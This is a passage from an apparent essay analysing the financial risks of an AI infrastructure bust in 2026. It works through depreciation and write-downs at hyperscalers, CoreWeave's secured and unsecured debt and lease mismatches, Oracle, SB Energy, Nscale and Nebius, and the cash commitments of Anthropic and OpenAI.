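A hyperscaler that stops building still owns the data centres it has finished. Suppose it bought $100 billion of servers that it expects to use for six years. Depreciation is $16.7 billion a year, so after two years the servers have a book value of $66.7 billion. Suppose the bubble then bursts and the servers would sell for only $25 billion.

If the company no longer expects the servers to bring in at least $66.7 billion over their remaining life, American rules require it to write them down to $25 billion and report a loss of $41.7 billion. The write-down uses no cash, because the company paid for the servers two years earlier. If it borrowed the money, it still owes its lenders the same amount.

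If it had assumed a three-year life instead, it would have charged the cost against profit sooner.

| Billions of dollars | Six-year life | Three-year life |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation per year | 16.7 | 33.3 |
| Value in the accounts after two years | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| What the servers would fetch | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Write-down | 41.7 | 8.3 |
| Total charged against profit | 75.0 | 75.0 |

Either way, the servers have lost $75 billion of value. Assuming a longer life raises reported profits during the boom but makes the write-down larger in the bust. The write-down then raises later reported profits, because only $25 billion is left to depreciate over the remaining four years. Yearly depreciation falls from $16.7 billion to about $6.3 billion, even though the business hasn't improved.

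Microsoft earned $46.0 billion in operating profit in the third quarter of 2026, so a write-down of $41.7 billion would equal about one quarter's operating profit. The danger from larger write-downs depends on a company's equity, which is the book value of its assets minus everything it owes. Advisor Perspectives reports that the four hyperscalers have between 18 and 51 cents of debt for every dollar of equity. If the most indebted of them wrote off half its equity, it would have about $1.02 of debt per dollar of remaining equity and would still own more than it owed. Oracle, with nearly $4 of debt per dollar of equity, has much less room to absorb write-downs.

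Those ratios leave out off-balance-sheet commitments. Advisor Perspectives concluded that these commitments complicated its view of the four firms as low-risk borrowers but didn't change it.

### How long AI chips last

Burry argues that the companies understate depreciation by assuming their chips will stay useful for too long. The companies themselves disagree about how long their servers will last. At the start of 2025, Amazon cut the assumed life of some servers from six years to five because AI was advancing so quickly, while Meta lengthened the assumed life of some of its own from five years to five and a half.

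A chip can become unprofitable to run long before it breaks. Suppose an old rack of chips rents for $100 a day and uses $40 of electricity. If new chips that do the same work with less power pushed the rent down to $35, the owner would switch off the old rack even though it still worked. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, add that chips could become obsolete sooner if developers change the way AI models work.

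Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, told investors in November 2025 that chips sold six years earlier were still running at full capacity. Nvidia has an interest in persuading customers that its chips last, but the claim is plausible because companies can use their newest chips to develop models and move older ones to simpler jobs. The claim is weak evidence about a bust, though, because customers at the time wanted more chips than they could get. In a glut, companies could rent newer chips cheaply and would have less reason to keep old ones running.

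If the hyperscalers depreciate their equipment over six years, this year's spending will add about $92 billion a year to their reported costs. If they depreciate it over three years, the spending would add about $171 billion a year, or roughly a third of their current operating profit.

The short life of chips matters less for whether the largest firms survive. A company that has stopped expanding doesn't need to replace every chip that wears out, especially if half its chips are idle. Short-lived chips are most dangerous to a company that must keep replacing them to retain its customers, or that took out a ten-year loan to buy chips that lasted three years.

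### When a data centre pays for itself

Wang and Chen give a simplified condition for AI spending to pay off in a given year:

AI Revenueₜ ≥ CapExₜ / L + Opexₜ + rKₜ

- AI Revenueₜ is income from AI in year t.
- CapExₜ is capital expenditure.
- L is the useful life of the equipment in years, so CapExₜ / L is one year's share of its price.
- Opexₜ is the year's running costs, such as power, cooling, staff and maintenance.
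- Kₜ is the money invested in the project.
- r is the cost of capital, the yearly return that lenders and shareholders require.

Van Nieuwerburgh's $8.2 billion campus has to earn about $1.06 billion a year above running costs just to recover its price. A 12% return for investors adds $980 million in the first year, bringing the total to about $2.05 billion. If the equipment lasts three years instead of six, the total rises to about $2.98 billion.

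The condition works for a campus built all at once, but it is too lenient for a company that builds every year. If a company spends $100 billion a year on servers that last six years, its annual charge under the formula is $16.7 billion. But by the sixth year it has six years' purchases in service, so it is using up $100 billion of servers annually. Applying the condition to Amazon would require adding up the yearly share of the cost of everything it still uses.

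A company can also fail the condition and survive. It may have accepted a poor return to avoid losing customers to a rival, and Wang and Chen warn that such defensive spending can destroy value. But if the company has enough other income, it still repays its lenders, and the loss falls on its shareholders.

Gartner (2026), a research firm, has made a similar calculation for the whole industry. It estimates that owners of AI data centres need a total of $8.5 trillion in revenue through 2030 to cover announced capital spending and financing costs and earn a 12% return. It expects them to get no more than $3.6 trillion, according to *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* (Hong, 2026). Gartner warns that more than $3.5 trillion of spending could be at risk of being written down by the end of 2030, rising to more than $4 trillion through 2032.

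A data centre that earns 5% a year falls short of Gartner's target but still makes money, so a $4.9 trillion gap in revenue doesn't mean that investors will lose $4.9 trillion. Gartner also expects no more than 30% of AI revenue to pay for the infrastructure, with much of the rest going to companies that sell models and applications. Microsoft and Alphabet sell those too, so they would receive some of the revenue that appears to be missing from their data centres.

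The estimate also depends on builders keeping up their current pace. Gartner forecasts $7.5 trillion of AI capital spending from 2025 through 2030, but $6 trillion of that comes after 2026. If the bubble burst at the end of 2026, builders would have spent about $1.5 trillion. If they wrote down a little under half of that, the same share as in Gartner's warning, they would lose about $700 billion worldwide. If the four hyperscalers bore nearly three quarters of that loss, in line with their share of this year's spending, they would lose about $500 billion, or roughly one year's operating profit.

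An early bust would therefore be much easier for the largest firms to absorb than a late one. By 2030 they could have several times as much investment to write down, and would probably have borrowed more to pay for it. Premise 3 gets weaker every year the boom continues, unless the firms' income keeps up.

### Can they reuse what they have built?

Zuckerberg told investors in October 2025 that if Meta built too much, it could slow down and grow into the capacity it had. This is a good reason to doubt that a burst bubble would leave data centres worthless. Meta can use spare chips to choose advertisements, and Google can use them for search.

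But a company takes time to grow into spare capacity, and its chips age in the meantime. If it has twice the computing it needs and its needs grow 20% a year, it would take nearly four years to use everything, and chips with a six-year life would have about two years left. If its needs grow 50% a year, it would take less than two years, and overbuilding would look like a minor mistake.

The company could also rent spare capacity to others, including rivals. SpaceXAI, which develops its own models, already rents computing to Anthropic. In a bust, though, the most obvious customers would be short of money, and every owner of an empty data centre would be competing for them.

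Renting out its empty capacity might do little to help Amazon. If it found new customers for half of the capacity left empty in the stress test, at half the old price, it would recover about $5.8 billion a quarter, more than enough to close the $2.2 billion shortfall left by its contracts. But its remaining customers would see the lower prices and ask for them too, and giving them a 25% price cut would wipe out the whole gain.

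Buildings and grid connections are easier to reuse than chips because they last much longer and a new owner can use them for newer equipment. But they make up only $2.6 billion of the $8.2 billion campus, or about a third. A company that waited out a long slump might keep most of the value of that third and lose most of the rest.

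## Data-centre companies and other heavy borrowers

If Amazon lost half its cloud revenue, its retail and advertising businesses would still bring in cash while it looked for new cloud customers. A neocloud has no comparable source of income. It borrows to build data centres for a few customers, and if one of them leaves or pays less, it still owes its lenders and landlords the same amount. Neoclouds would probably be among the first firms to fail in a bust. CoreWeave's disclosures about its debts show how that might happen.

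### Who pays CoreWeave

CoreWeave rents AI chips to Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and a growing number of smaller customers. *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company's revenue rose 168% in a year to $3.66 billion in the third quarter of 2026. CoreWeave still lost $709 million, because its interest bill of $846 million exceeded its operating profit of $207 million.

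CoreWeave depends on a single customer far less than it used to. According to its *2025 Annual Report*, one customer made up 85% of its backlog at the start of 2025, and none made up more than 35% by the end of the year. *Customer Concentration, Explained* (Sean, 2026) reports that CoreWeave's largest customer supplied 30% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

CoreWeave expects to keep depending on a few large customers, according to its annual filing, quoted in *Wiki/Primary documents*. The filing reports that Meta initially agreed to pay the company up to $14.2 billion through December 2031, and that OpenAI agreed in one contract to pay it up to $6.5 billion through May 2031.

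CoreWeave could lose OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft as customers in a bust. OpenAI might run out of money before its contract ends. Meta and Microsoft would almost certainly keep paying until their contracts ended, but they might not renew, because both own data centres and in a glut would fill those before renting anyone else's.

### How CoreWeave borrows against chips and contracts

Suppose CoreWeave wins a contract that needs $1 billion of equipment. It sets up a subsidiary to hold the chips and the contract, and a group of lenders agrees to advance money as the chips arrive. The customer pays into the subsidiary's own account, and that cash goes first to loan payments, then to the parent company. The loan is secured by the chips and the contract, which the lenders can take if the subsidiary stops paying.

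The lenders rarely cover the whole $1 billion. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) reviewed CoreWeave's seven loan agreements in *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* and found that they finance between 60% and 90% of the equipment's cost. The newest covers up to 70% of capital spending, which would leave the parent company to provide $300 million.

CoreWeave's parent company has raised much of its share of the group's debt by selling unsecured bonds, which give holders no claim on any particular chip. The group's debt rose by $25.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026. By Cape Fear's count, only $8.0 billion of that was in the subsidiaries. The other $17.9 billion was borrowed by the parent or was credit from equipment suppliers, and it included $14.5 billion of unsecured bonds, some of them convertible into shares.

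The invented chip-rental firm from earlier shows why the difference matters to lenders. It owed $8 billion and had $500 million in cash and chips that would sell for $4 billion. Suppose $5 billion of its debt was secured on the chips and the other $3 billion was unsecured bonds. The secured lenders sell the chips and are still owed $1 billion. If the parent guaranteed their loan, they can claim that $1 billion alongside the bondholders, and the two groups share the $500 million in proportion to their claims. The secured lenders then recover about 82 cents on the dollar and the bondholders about 12.

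CoreWeave's parent company guarantees most of its subsidiaries' loans. In June 2026, lenders could pursue the parent for about $31.4 billion of CoreWeave's $35.1 billion of debt, according to its second-quarter results (CoreWeave, 2026). Total debt had reached $46.9 billion by the end of September.

Lenders charge for the extra risk. In March 2026 CoreWeave borrowed at about 5.9% on part of a secured loan with an investment-grade rating, while one issue of its unsecured bonds pays 9.75%, according to Burns (2026) in *CoreWeave Debt Tumbles Anew as Korean Neocloud IPO Tanks*. By late October the price of those bonds had fallen enough to give new buyers a yield of about 16% a year. In November the company said it would not sell more unsecured debt at such yields through 2027.

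CoreWeave also has very little equity to absorb losses. In June it had assets with a book value of $77.1 billion and liabilities of $72.0 billion, which left $5.0 billion of equity. It had $7 of debt for every dollar of equity, compared with at most 51 cents at the four hyperscalers. Writing down its $46.7 billion of property and equipment by 11% would have wiped out its equity.

### Fifteen-year leases and five-year contracts

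CoreWeave mostly rents its buildings. It signs leases of 15 years or more but sells the computing capacity in those buildings for shorter terms, according to Parekh, citing The New York Times. Its customer contracts averaged about five years at the end of 2025.

Landlords want long leases to satisfy their own lenders, while customers don't want to be tied to chips that will soon be out of date. Meta got a short lease on its Louisiana campus by guaranteeing the campus's value. A young company's guarantee would be worth much less to a landlord, so CoreWeave accepts long leases and risks not finding another customer.

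The lease debt in the company's accounts doubled from $8.2 billion to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Fortune (2025) reported that by November 2025 the company had also signed leases worth $34 billion that were due to start by 2028.

Some investors compare CoreWeave to WeWork, which took long leases on offices, rented out desks for much shorter periods and went bankrupt in 2023. CoreWeave rejects the comparison. It has a point, because many WeWork customers could leave within months, while Meta has a contract with CoreWeave until 2031. But a company with a fifteen-year lease and a five-year customer contract still has to find customers for the last ten years.

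The loans can outlast the contracts too. CoreWeave's earlier loans of this kind came due by the time the contracts backing them ended. In August it took out a roughly five-year, $2.6 billion loan backed by contracts that average about three years, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $2.6 Billion Loan Facility* (2026). The law firm, which worked on the deal, presents this as a sign that lenders are confident demand for AI chips will last.

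Suppose a data centre takes in 100 a year, spends 40 on its lease and running costs, and pays 45 on its loans. When the first contract ends, computing has become cheaper and the customer renews at 60% of the old price.

| Per year | First contract | Renewed, loan still outstanding | Renewed, loan repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Lease and running costs | −40 | −40 | −40 |
| Loan payments | −45 | −45 | 0 |
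| Cash left | 15 | −25 | 20 |

If the loan and the contract end together, the firm still makes 20 a year after the price cut. If the contract lasts three years and the loan five, the firm makes 45 in the first three years and loses 50 in the next two. It loses money in any year when it still owes the lenders and the price has fallen by more than 15%.

The long lease becomes a problem later. Suppose that 25 of the 40 is rent, and that after five years the customer leaves and nobody replaces it. By then the firm has repaid its loan, and it can save the other 15, which it spends on power and staff. But it still owes rent of 25 a year for another ten years, or 250 in total.

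At least one real loan agreement treats a price cut much as the example does. Cape Fear found a clause in one of CoreWeave's older loans that applies if a customer renegotiates certain contracts to pay less. The repayments stay the same unless the lenders agree to lower them, so CoreWeave would have to cover the difference with other money.

Prices may not fall. Fortune (2026) reports that in August 2026 CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, told analysts that the company's near-term capacity was "effectively sold out". A customer whose contract ended that month would have had little bargaining power. But this shows only how renewals go in a boom, and the lenders behind the August loan are relying on what happens around 2029.

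### Does the backlog cover the debts?

When CoreWeave's shares and bonds fell in October, Intrator told employees in a memo that the company's backlog was more than enough to support its debts (Ma, 2026, *'How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine?'*). The backlog was $132.5 billion at the end of September, nearly three times the debt.

A backlog measures revenue, but lenders are paid from what is left after costs. At the start of its three-year contract, the invented data centre has a backlog of 300 and owes loan payments of 225 over five years. After lease and running costs, only 180 of the 300 is left, which is 45 less than it owes. A five-year contract would leave 300 after costs, enough to cover the loan payments.

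CoreWeave's margin is close to the one in the example. In the second quarter, its earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and share-based pay were 59% of revenue. At that rate, $132.5 billion of backlog would leave about $78 billion for lenders, comfortably more than the $46.9 billion it owed plus several years of interest. So the first objection does not refute Intrator's claim.

The second objection is harder to answer, because CoreWeave hasn't finished building what it needs to earn that money. At the third quarter's pace, its working data centres would bring in about $73 billion over five years. The remaining $59 billion or so of the backlog depends on capacity that had yet to open. After costs, the $73 billion would leave about $43 billion, slightly less than the debt even before interest. (This is a little unfair to CoreWeave, since some of the debt has already paid for equipment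 that isn't yet running.)

CoreWeave therefore has to keep spending to collect the revenue in its backlog. It plans capital expenditure of $37 billion to $39 billion in 2026, nearly three times its expected revenue. By its own definition, backlog revenue is also conditional on delivering the service. If a site opens late, the revenue is delayed but interest is still due on schedule. A hyperscaler can protect itself in a bust by halting construction, but if CoreWeave did that, it would lose part of the backlog it is relying on to repay its lenders.

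Customers are now paying for some of the building in advance. CoreWeave expects to collect about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits in the three months after its November results. In the third quarter it took in $2.1 billion this way, more than its entire operating cash flow (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow*). Its free cash flow was still about −$7.5 billion. Without the advances it would have been about −$9.6 billion, so $9 billion would pay for roughly three months of building at that pace.

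Prepayments are safer for CoreWeave than bonds because CoreWeave repays them with computing services rather than cash. But they make its backlog a weaker defence, because revenue stays in the backlog until CoreWeave earns it, even if the customer has already paid and CoreWeave has spent the money. By June, customers had paid $9.7 billion for services they had not yet received.

The most dangerous year may be 2027, when CoreWeave has to repay $11.0 billion of principal. Three months earlier, the amount due that year was $6.2 billion. Cape Fear estimates that, at the third quarter's pace, the subsidiaries' accounts would leave 43% to 62% of the $11.0 billion uncovered, so the parent would have to find $4.7 billion to $6.8 billion. CoreWeave could probably raise that in an ordinary year, since it had $5.5 billion of cash in June and plans to sell up to 35 million new shares. If lenders and shareholders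 had lost interest in AI by then, it would run short of cash, however large its backlog.

### Oracle

Oracle is harder to classify. It is nearly fifty years old, makes a profit, and sells databases that banks and governments would find very difficult to replace. It also had little debt during the dot-com crash and came through safely. Premise 1 alone would therefore place Oracle among the survivors.

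At the end of November 2025 Oracle owed about $108 billion, and it has borrowed more since. Over the previous twelve months its operations had brought in about $22 billion and it had spent about $35 billion on long-lived assets, so its free cash flow was about −$13 billion. In July 2026 Standard & Poor's cut its credit rating to BBB−, the lowest investment grade, according to *AI債務市場急凍* (商傳媒, a Taiwanese news service, 2026). One more cut would make its bonds junk, which many of the funds that hold them aren't allowed to own.

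Oracle's backlog was $523 billion in November 2025, almost five times its debt. More than half of that backlog appears to come from OpenAI, which reportedly agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing over roughly five years. Oracle had also signed $248 billion of leases that hadn't yet begun, nearly all for data centres and cloud capacity, with terms of 15 to 19 years. Oracle has the same mismatch as CoreWeave at a much larger scale, and more of its expected income comes from one customer, which can pay only if investors keep funding it or its own revenue grows enormously.

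Suppose OpenAI stops paying before the new data centres earn anything and Oracle can't find other tenants. Suppose Oracle also cuts its capital expenditure to about $7 billion a year, as in its 2024 financial year, and still has the $22 billion a year from its operations. The new leases, spread over 17 years, would cost $14.6 billion a year, leaving Oracle less than $1 billion a year before repaying any debt.

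Oracle could improve on that by stopping its dividend, which costs more than $5 billion a year, selling shares or a division, and renting out some of the space cheaply. Its software customers would give lenders a reason to refinance its bonds as they fell due. But the test also assumes that Oracle's other AI customers keep paying, and the debt figure is a year old. Oracle would probably survive if it stopped building early, but if it carried on until most of the new sites were finished, it could depend on its lenders' leniency for years.

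Lenders have already become less patient. In September, banks including Santander and Jefferies were struggling to sell on a loan of about $18 billion for Project Jupiter, Oracle's data-centre project in New Mexico. 商傳媒 reports quotes of 89 to 91 cents on the dollar. Selling the whole loan at those prices would lose the banks $1.6 billion to $2.0 billion. Investors were worried about construction delays and the site's power supply as well as Oracle's debts, so the discount reflects more than the risk that Oracle will default.

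Oracle is now a speculative peer by the definition used here, because it needs either AI income to grow or investors to keep lending. But unlike CoreWeave, it has a profitable business to fall back on. AT&T was in a similar position in 2000.

### SB Energy, Nscale and Nebius

CoreWeave at least has dozens of working data centres. Some of its rivals have sold far more computing capacity than they can yet supply, and need to raise most of the money to build it.

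SB Energy hasn't completed a single data centre. SoftBank, the Japanese investment company, owns most of it, and OpenAI and Nvidia are also backers. Parekh, citing the Financial Times, reports that it has $430 billion of contracted revenue, mostly from OpenAI, and needs $174 billion to build what it has promised. It had planned to sell shares at a valuation of $50 billion but has put the sale on hold. Selling a fifth of the company at that price would have raised $10 billion, about 6% of what it needs.

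SoftBank would struggle to rescue SB Energy in a bust. Much of its wealth is in shares of technology companies, including OpenAI, so it would be trying to raise money by selling or borrowing against assets whose prices were collapsing. It has also been borrowing heavily, issuing about $10 billion of junk-rated bonds in September 2026 alone. SoftBank survived the dot-com crash after its shares lost more than 90% of their value, partly because it kept a stake in Alibaba that later became very valuable. A similar investment might save it again, but SB Energy's lenders can't count on one.

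Nscale, a British neocloud, had about 25,000 advanced chips running in August and plans for nearly 500,000. Microsoft and Anthropic account for about 85% of its contracts. Anthropic's contract is worth $45 billion, but the company can withdraw if a large project in West Virginia falls too far behind. In October Microsoft pulled out of Nscale's first British data centre, which may not get a grid connection until the 2030s. Nscale says that its relationship with Microsoft hasn't changed and that it is considering other sites and sources of power.

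Nscale hoped to raise up to $3 billion by selling shares. If each of the 475,000 missing chips cost $40,000, the chips alone would total $19 billion, more than six times that amount. Nscale will therefore have to borrow heavily against contracts that its customers may be able to cancel. Delays are also common. Parekh cites figures from the research firm RegLayer showing that at least 47 large American data-centre projects were delayed, withdrawn or blocked in 2026.

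Nebius, based in Amsterdam, plans data centres that would draw 5 gigawatts of power and cost about $250 billion. Its chief executive says it has raised perhaps 20% of that, so it still needs around $200 billion. The $5.75 billion of convertible bonds it sold in August, one of the largest fundraisings by any neocloud that year, covered less than 3% of the gap.

Part of that issue pays only 0.5% interest because investors can convert the bonds into shares if the price rises far enough. If Nebius's share price collapses, they will want their money back instead, and the company will have to repay that part like ordinary debt when it falls due in 2030.

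Nebius and Nscale do have one advantage over CoreWeave, which is that they can still cancel part of their plans because they haven't yet borrowed most of the money. If investors refused to fund the remaining 80% of Nebius's programme, the company would end up much smaller than it hoped, but it wouldn't owe $250 billion.

### What higher interest rates do

In autumn 2026 the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates again to fight inflation. Ma reports that the Iran war and higher oil prices had pushed bond yields to their highest in more than 20 years.

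The invented data centre would pay 45 a year on a five-year loan of 180 at 8% interest. At 12%, it would pay 50 a year, and its yearly surplus would drop from 15 to 10. A 10% fall in the price would then eliminate the surplus, compared with 15% at the lower interest rate.

Higher rates hurt landlords more than chip buyers, because landlords borrow for longer and interest makes up more of the cost of a long loan. An increase in the interest rate from 8% to 12% raises the payments on a five-year loan by 11% and on a twenty-year loan by 31%. A developer that has agreed the rent before fixing its own borrowing costs could lose its whole profit. A developer that hasn't yet agreed the rent will ask its tenant for more, and the tenant may be a neocloud that has already promised its customers a price.

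The cost of existing debt rises more slowly. Some of CoreWeave's loans have floating rates, which move with the market. An extra percentage point on the $4.3 billion it had drawn on its two newest loans by September would cost $43 million a year, which is small compared with its interest bill of $846 million a quarter. That bill took about 23% of quarterly revenue, almost the same share as a year earlier, so revenue growth had so far kept up with borrowing. Refinancing is a bigger risk. If CoreWeave had to refinance the $11.0 billion due in 2027, it would pay about $800 million a year in interest at the 7% to 7.5% it hopes to get on its next secured loan, but $1.65 billion at 15%.

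High interest rates hardly affect hyperscalers by comparison. Morgan Stanley considers Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft largely insensitive to them, because these companies have little debt for their size and expect good returns on their investments. The bank earns fees from selling bonds, which gives it some incentive to take that view, but the interest costs calculated earlier support it.

### Why AI borrowing fell in September

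Parekh's figures for AI borrowing, $113 billion in June and $23 billion in September, come from Morgan Stanley. 高's *9月AI债发行突然“踩刹车”* describes the bank's report, which counts AI-related debt issued worldwide. The details suggest that the 80% fall was due to something other than lenders abandoning the weakest companies.

In September no company sold AI-related investment-grade bonds in the American market, where the hyperscalers usually borrow most. Companies with weaker credit raised about $14 billion, roughly 60% of the month's total, and SoftBank's bonds made up most of that. Much of the fall in borrowing therefore came from strong borrowers staying away, while at least one very risky borrower could still raise billions.

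Morgan Stanley called the slowdown a pause and gave three reasons. Companies had done much of the year's borrowing early, bringing the total for the first nine months to $466 billion, more than double the figure for all of 2025. Local opposition, permits and power shortages were holding up new data centres. The jump in interest rates had also forced some developers to renegotiate their projects' terms. Hyperscalers can wait out all three, but a neocloud with half-finished buildings can't wait for long.

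Morgan Stanley expected borrowing to recover in the last quarter, and it probably did. Microsoft alone priced $25 billion of bonds in late October. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports an estimate of $599 billion for AI-related debt issued in 2026 as of 28 November. If that estimate covers the same kinds of debt as Morgan Stanley's, companies borrowed about $133 billion in October and November.

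A recovery in the total could hide a worse market for neoclouds. In October Firmus, an Australian neocloud, abandoned a share sale within three days of starting to market it. CoreWeave gave up on unsecured bonds for the time being and turned to secured loans and customer prepayments. Luke Yang, an analyst at Morningstar, told Burns that selling shares or convertible bonds had become the natural choice for the company because ordinary debt was so expensive. Goldman Sachs, however, argued that investors were overestimating CoreWeave's future borrowing costs.

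## What would happen to the independent AI labs

CoreWeave, Oracle and SB Energy all expect OpenAI to pay them for computing for years, and Nscale expects the same of Anthropic. According to the survival argument, a bust would ruin both labs. OpenAI fits that prediction fairly well, since it lost more than a dollar for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic fits it less well, since it came close to breaking even and, after its share sale in November, had enough money to pay its bills for about two years even if every customer left.

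### Labs with a parent company

Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, and Meta has its own lab. The parent companies cover these labs' losses. In 2019, Alphabet forgave £1.1 billion of loans to DeepMind, whereas an outside lender would have wanted its money back or a large part of the company.

A profitable parent company can carry a division's losses for a long time. Meta's virtual reality division lost $4.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and has lost more than $70 billion since late 2020, but Meta's advertising business still covers the losses. If OpenAI had been a division of Alphabet, its reported third-quarter loss of $10.9 billion would have used up about 27% of Alphabet's operating profit. Alphabet would still have paid all its suppliers, though its shareholders would have complained.

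A wealthy parent company can still cut back its AI lab. Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division in October 2025, in the middle of the boom. In a bust, Alphabet or Meta could shrink or close its lab and still pay everyone it owes, so a parent's wealth protects a lab's suppliers and lenders better than it protects the lab itself.

### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's revenue was $16,956 million in the third quarter of 2026, up 47% from the second quarter and about twelve times the figure a year earlier. These numbers come from the company's amended prospectus, filed on 2 November, which Rijo (2026) examines in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The company made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter but an operating loss of $567 million in the third.

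Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on two costs. It paid $5.0 billion for computing rented at short notice, which is much more expensive than computing under its long-term contracts. It also recorded a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for a programme that matches employees' charitable donations. Without that charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

The net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of it was an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares. Suppose an investor holds a $10 billion note that converts into a fixed number of shares, and the shares triple in value. The note is now worth $30 billion, so the company records a $20 billion loss, although it has paid out no cash. Anthropic's net loss in the first half of 2026 was about $80.7 billion for the same reason. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company's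 cash flow over those six months was positive, at $3.9 billion. A falling share price would turn such charges into gains, so net profit would be a poor guide to Anthropic's financial health in a bust too.

Anthropic had raised $141 billion over its life and still had $131 billion of it, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the October prospectus. In November it received about $91.6 billion from its public share sale and $26.0 billion from a private sale to Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other companies, before fees (Anthropic, 2026). The share price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026). The shares began trading in the same week that the Nasdaq fell 10%. The sale was well timed, as Amazon's bond sale had been in February 2000.

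These sums total nearly $250 billion. Alphabet held $127 billion in cash and securities at the end of 2025, the most of the four hyperscalers.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic has about $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026), about $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. Almost all the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045.

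How firmly these contracts bind Anthropic varies a great deal:

| Supplier | Amount | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|
| Google (cloud) | At least $121.3 billion to July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaks the contract |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion to April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaks the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion to May 2033 | As above for Microsoft, or for capacity it never delivers |
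| Broadcom-related chip leases | About $161.2 billion | Mostly no |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion to 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |

The updated cloud minimums come from Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) sets out the terms for leaving. The Broadcom figure comes from KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters report on a confidential draft of the prospectus.

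Anthropic must pay the minimums in its cloud contracts whether or not it uses the computing. The rent it pays SpaceXAI should reach about $3.1 billion a month in December 2026, or $37 billion a year, but Anthropic could stop paying it by the middle of 2027.

A bust might release Anthropic from some of the other contracts. About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion total depends on conditions, such as suppliers raising finance or getting permits, or comes with a right to cancel. If lenders stopped funding the suppliers, some of the promised data centres would never open, and Anthropic would owe nothing for them. However, Anthropic expects to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion under agreements with no fixed price, which the total excludes.

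Anthropic's customers have committed to pay it much less than it has committed to spend. They can mostly cut their usage with little or no notice, Kahn reports. Contracts that committed customers to future payments were worth about $10.8 billion in June 2026, less than a sixth of the bills Anthropic had due in the following year. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that to meet its commitments, "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly."

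### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI is a private company and publishes no accounts. Most of what outsiders know comes from reporters who have seen what it tells investors.

*OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) summarizes several press reports on the company's results. The Information and Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the results, put third-quarter revenue at $10 billion, nearly 50% more than in the second quarter. The Wall Street Journal saw documents showing that the adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion over the same period. Because revenue grew faster than the loss, the loss per dollar of revenue fell from $1.50 to $1.09.

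The adjusted loss leaves out $2.6 billion of share-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a report published on a Chinese financial site. With that pay included, the loss would be $13.5 billion. Neither figure equals the cash OpenAI used, which could be higher if it paid for equipment in advance or lower if customers paid OpenAI in advance.

A few figures come from OpenAI directly. Greg Brockman, its president, said in November that businesses now supply more than half of its revenue. In August the company said that advertising in ChatGPT was bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year, as Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, recounts. That is about 2% of the $50 billion annualised revenue that OpenAI reported to investors for the end of September. (Annualised revenue is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve.)

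Anthropic's revenue lead over OpenAI is smaller than the gap between $17 billion and $10 billion, because Anthropic counts the full value of sales made through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of those sales. But differences in how the companies count revenue could not explain a $10.9 billion loss.

OpenAI's commitments are harder to determine. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $730.4 billion in computing contracts for the company, including about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. Amazon's share appears to be about $138 billion, which leaves about $42 billion for everyone else. The total therefore can't include most of SB Energy's $430 billion of contracted revenue, much of which OpenAI is supposed to pay. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the terms on which it could cancel most of these contracts.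 Spread over five years, the Oracle contract alone would cost $60 billion a year, more than OpenAI's annualised revenue.

### A year without new money

Anthropic's accounts allow a rough estimate of how long its money would last if investors refused to fund either lab any further after Anthropic's November share sale closed.

The estimate starts with $240 billion of cash, which includes the money raised in November and allows for fees and any spending by Anthropic after June. For simplicity, it counts from the end of September 2026, when the payment timetable begins. It assumes that Anthropic pays everything due under its contracts and signs no new ones, and that the $69.8 billion covers whatever it must pay SpaceXAI before leaving. After the first year, contract payments due by the end of 2030 average about $116 billion a year. Costs other than computing ran at about $10 billion a year in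 the first half of 2026, which the estimate doubles to $20 billion because the company has grown so quickly.

| Billions of dollars | Revenue stays at Q3 pace | Revenue halves | Revenue disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue per year | 67.8 | 33.9 | 0 |
| Contracts due in the first year | −69.8 | −69.8 | −69.8 |
| Other costs | −20.0 | −20.0 | −20.0 |
| Change in cash, first year | −22.0 | −55.9 | −89.8 |
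| Change in cash, each later year | −68.4 | −102.3 | −136.2 |
| Time until the cash runs out | 4.2 years | 2.8 years | 2.1 years |

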